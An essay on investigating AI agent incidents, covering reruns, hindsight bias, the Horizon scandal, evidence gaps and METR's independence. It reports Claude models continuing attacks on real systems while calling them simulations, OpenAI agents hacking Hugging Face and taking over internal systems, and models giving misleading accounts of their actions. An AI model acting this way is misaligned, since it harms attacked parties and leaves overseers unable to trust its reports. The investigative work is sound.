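Statements about what a model believed belong among the judgements. When Anthropic first disclosed the three Claude incidents in July, it said they were closer to operational failures, and that Claude appeared to have believed its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this in its longer assessment, saying it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when the only evidence was Claude's own statements. It was a fact that Claude wrote "this is a simulation", or words to that effect, but Anthropic inferred that Claude believed it, and that inference was probably too generous.

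Anthropic changed its mind partly because it could rerun the model. It restarted Claude Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript and altered the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed separate copies of the model the outputs of the same tool calls, one at a time. These copies were much more likely to interpret the outputs as signs of a real system.

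Software companies often hold blameless reviews after a failure, a practice explained in Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The reviewers assume that everyone acted reasonably on the information they had, and look for the conditions that made the failure possible. People who don't fear punishment are more willing to say what they did. Annex 13 similarly excludes blame and liability from the purpose of an investigation.

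This assurance works for the staff who built the shop's harness and set its permissions, but it achieves little with an agent. A model has no job to lose, and it may give a misleading account because training rewarded such accounts. The useful part of the practice is looking beyond whoever made the last mistake. After finding that the model typed the wrong amount, the shop still has to explain why the refund form accepted ten times the amount on the ticket.

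### Judging a run by how it ended

Knowing the outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of obscure historical events and told some of them how each had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore it.

Outcomes also affect how harshly experts judge a decision. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991, *Journal of the American Medical Association*) asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases. For the same case, some reviewers read that the patient's injury was temporary and others that it was permanent. Reviewers rated the care appropriate 31 percentage points less often when the injury was permanent.

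Someone who already knows about the €480 will see the amount box in the screenshot as an obvious warning. But the support worker had a dozen other tickets open and a message that the refund had gone through. To judge her fairly, the investigator should list what was on her screen at the time. Another precaution is to give a colleague the records up to the click on Confirm, mixed with some from runs that ended well, and ask which look wrong.

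An investigator can restart the same model from the same point, with no memory of what followed, which is impossible with a person. In one incident Anthropic studied, an internal research model realised its target was real and stopped. When the company reran the model, it continued the attack in most runs. An investigator who saw only the real run would have credited the model with restraint, when it had probably stopped by luck. The shop could rerun the refund a hundred times in a test copy of its admin page. A single error would suggest a slip, while forty would suggest that something on the page misleads the model.

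Rerunning an incident requires the same model version and a faithful copy of its environment, and the model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In the Hugging Face case, nobody could rerun the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

### When the record accuses a person

The shop's agent shares a staff account, so a manager who trusts the agent's log could accuse the support worker of making the €35 refund on order 4480, which the log omits. Such an accusation can harm the person accused, as a case in the UK showed.

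From 1999, the Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the branch's subpostmaster responsible, and UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon. In December 2019, the High Court found that faults in the software could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew, and had in effect left defendants to prove the system wrong.

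They had little chance of doing so. Fujitsu held a more detailed audit record, but subpostmasters couldn't obtain it themselves and the Post Office often didn't request it. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales had also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and subpostmasters depended on the Post Office, their accuser, for that evidence.

The shop should therefore not act against an employee based on its own system's log. It should give her the full record, let someone she trusts examine it, and tell her about known faults in the harness, including faults found in other people's runs.

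An agent's log is easier to dispute than Horizon's records in one way and harder in others. A refund leaves a second entry at the payment provider, which has no stake in who made the refund, while subpostmasters had no comparable outside record of many of the disputed transactions. But engineers could in principle reproduce faults in accounting software like Horizon, whereas an agent may do something different on the next run. An agent also writes a fluent explanation of what it did, which a manager may find more persuasive than a column of figures. Often the operator is the one defending itself, using the log against a customer. The customer is still in the subpostmaster's position and needs the same access.

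### Reporting the gaps

An incident report should describe gaps in the evidence as carefully as its other findings. For each gap, it should state which record is missing and for what period, why it is missing if known, which conclusion the gap weakens, and what would fill it. For example, a report that no log entry exists for the refund on order 4480 is more useful if it adds that the harness restarted that morning and that the browser company might still have a recording.

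METR does this well in most places. It marks quotations it had to paraphrase, points out figures based on reconstructed times, and says which analyses it ran only on the smaller collection. It also admits that its investigators no longer remember some of the searches they ran on the first visit, and that they found one of the agents' more ambitious experiments too late to determine how it ended. They lost access to the data when they left the building. NIST advises investigators to record their own actions to prevent such record-keeping failures, and a list of every search, with its date, wording and the data it covered, would have been enough.

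### The dispute over independence

OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day that METR and Redwood published their 91-page report (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The two reports don't confirm each other, because METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* soon questioned whether METR's report was independent, objecting that OpenAI had chosen the dates and the questions. The investigators couldn't ask how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents had later taken over parts of OpenAI's own systems. One commenter argued that METR should have asked for the earlier transcripts, in which the coordination began, and publicly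 withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Another asked why the analysts hadn't run on a competitor's model. The report doesn't make clear whether OpenAI had ruled this out.

Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back when their data proved inadequate, and that a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone. That seems like a sound argument against withdrawing, which would have left the public with only OpenAI's account. But it doesn't answer the complaint about scope, because returning to study the same week can't explain what happened in May.

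OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed details about the container resets. But METR could publish the scope and the terms, and it states that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore judge roughly how much is missing.

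The investigators may also have held things back themselves, which is harder to see from outside. METR took no payment, but its access depends on companies inviting it. METR acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The critics' strongest point is that readers can't measure such an influence, however honest the investigators are.

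The terms of outside reviews have varied since. For METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It says evaluators need independence and shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. Greater access hasn't always meant more public evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined research speed rather than an incident. The evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

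One of the LessWrong critics wanted investigators to have the powers of the NTSB. Annex 13 requires an accident authority to be independent and to have unrestricted authority over its investigation. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides the scope and determines the probable cause. METR has no such legal power, and a company can decline to call it in. The comparison is imperfect because a published account of a crash rarely helps a competitor build a better aircraft, while details of how a model was trained might help a competitor build a better model. This is a reason to keep some training methods secret, but not to let the company under investigation choose the questions.

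### What investigators need

METR had set out its own standard in July 2026, before it entered OpenAI's offices. As The Decoder reports, it proposed that AI companies keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. A full investigation might take weeks or months. A narrower first one could give the public the basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation was of the narrower kind, and it fell well short of the full list:

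| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, with a bit over 90% of the activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
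| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| For deeper study, retraining without parts of the data | Out of scope |

The agreement for the Claude incidents comes closer. According to Anthropic, METR will have eight weeks, with an option to extend, and may examine transcripts from outside the incident period. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators.

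*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains why an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and tool information. It divides causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as hidden instructions on a web page, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. Any of these could have caused the refund error. Training might have left the model careless with decimal points, the form might have moved the point, or the model might have misread the ticket. A transcript alone would seldom show which one did. The paper also notes that existing incident databases rely mostly on public information, which leaves out prompts, reasoning and browser history. It recommends that developers and deployers keep this material and give it to investigators on request.

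Someone also has to make the evidence public, as far as possible. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, but the essay gives a personal view. The essay describes the science of loss-of-control risk as immature, with no settled methods and few company claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. If only a trusted group has access to the evidence, other researchers can't check the group's reasoning or learn from its mistakes.

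METR won't visit a small operator, but the operator can settle the same matters in its contracts before an incident. The shop's agreement with the supplier of its agent should specify who may call an investigation and who sets its scope. It should list the records each side must hand over, with a deadline in days, and require the supplier to keep the model version available until the investigation ends. It should also let the investigator publish the terms of the work and disclose whether either side removed anything important.
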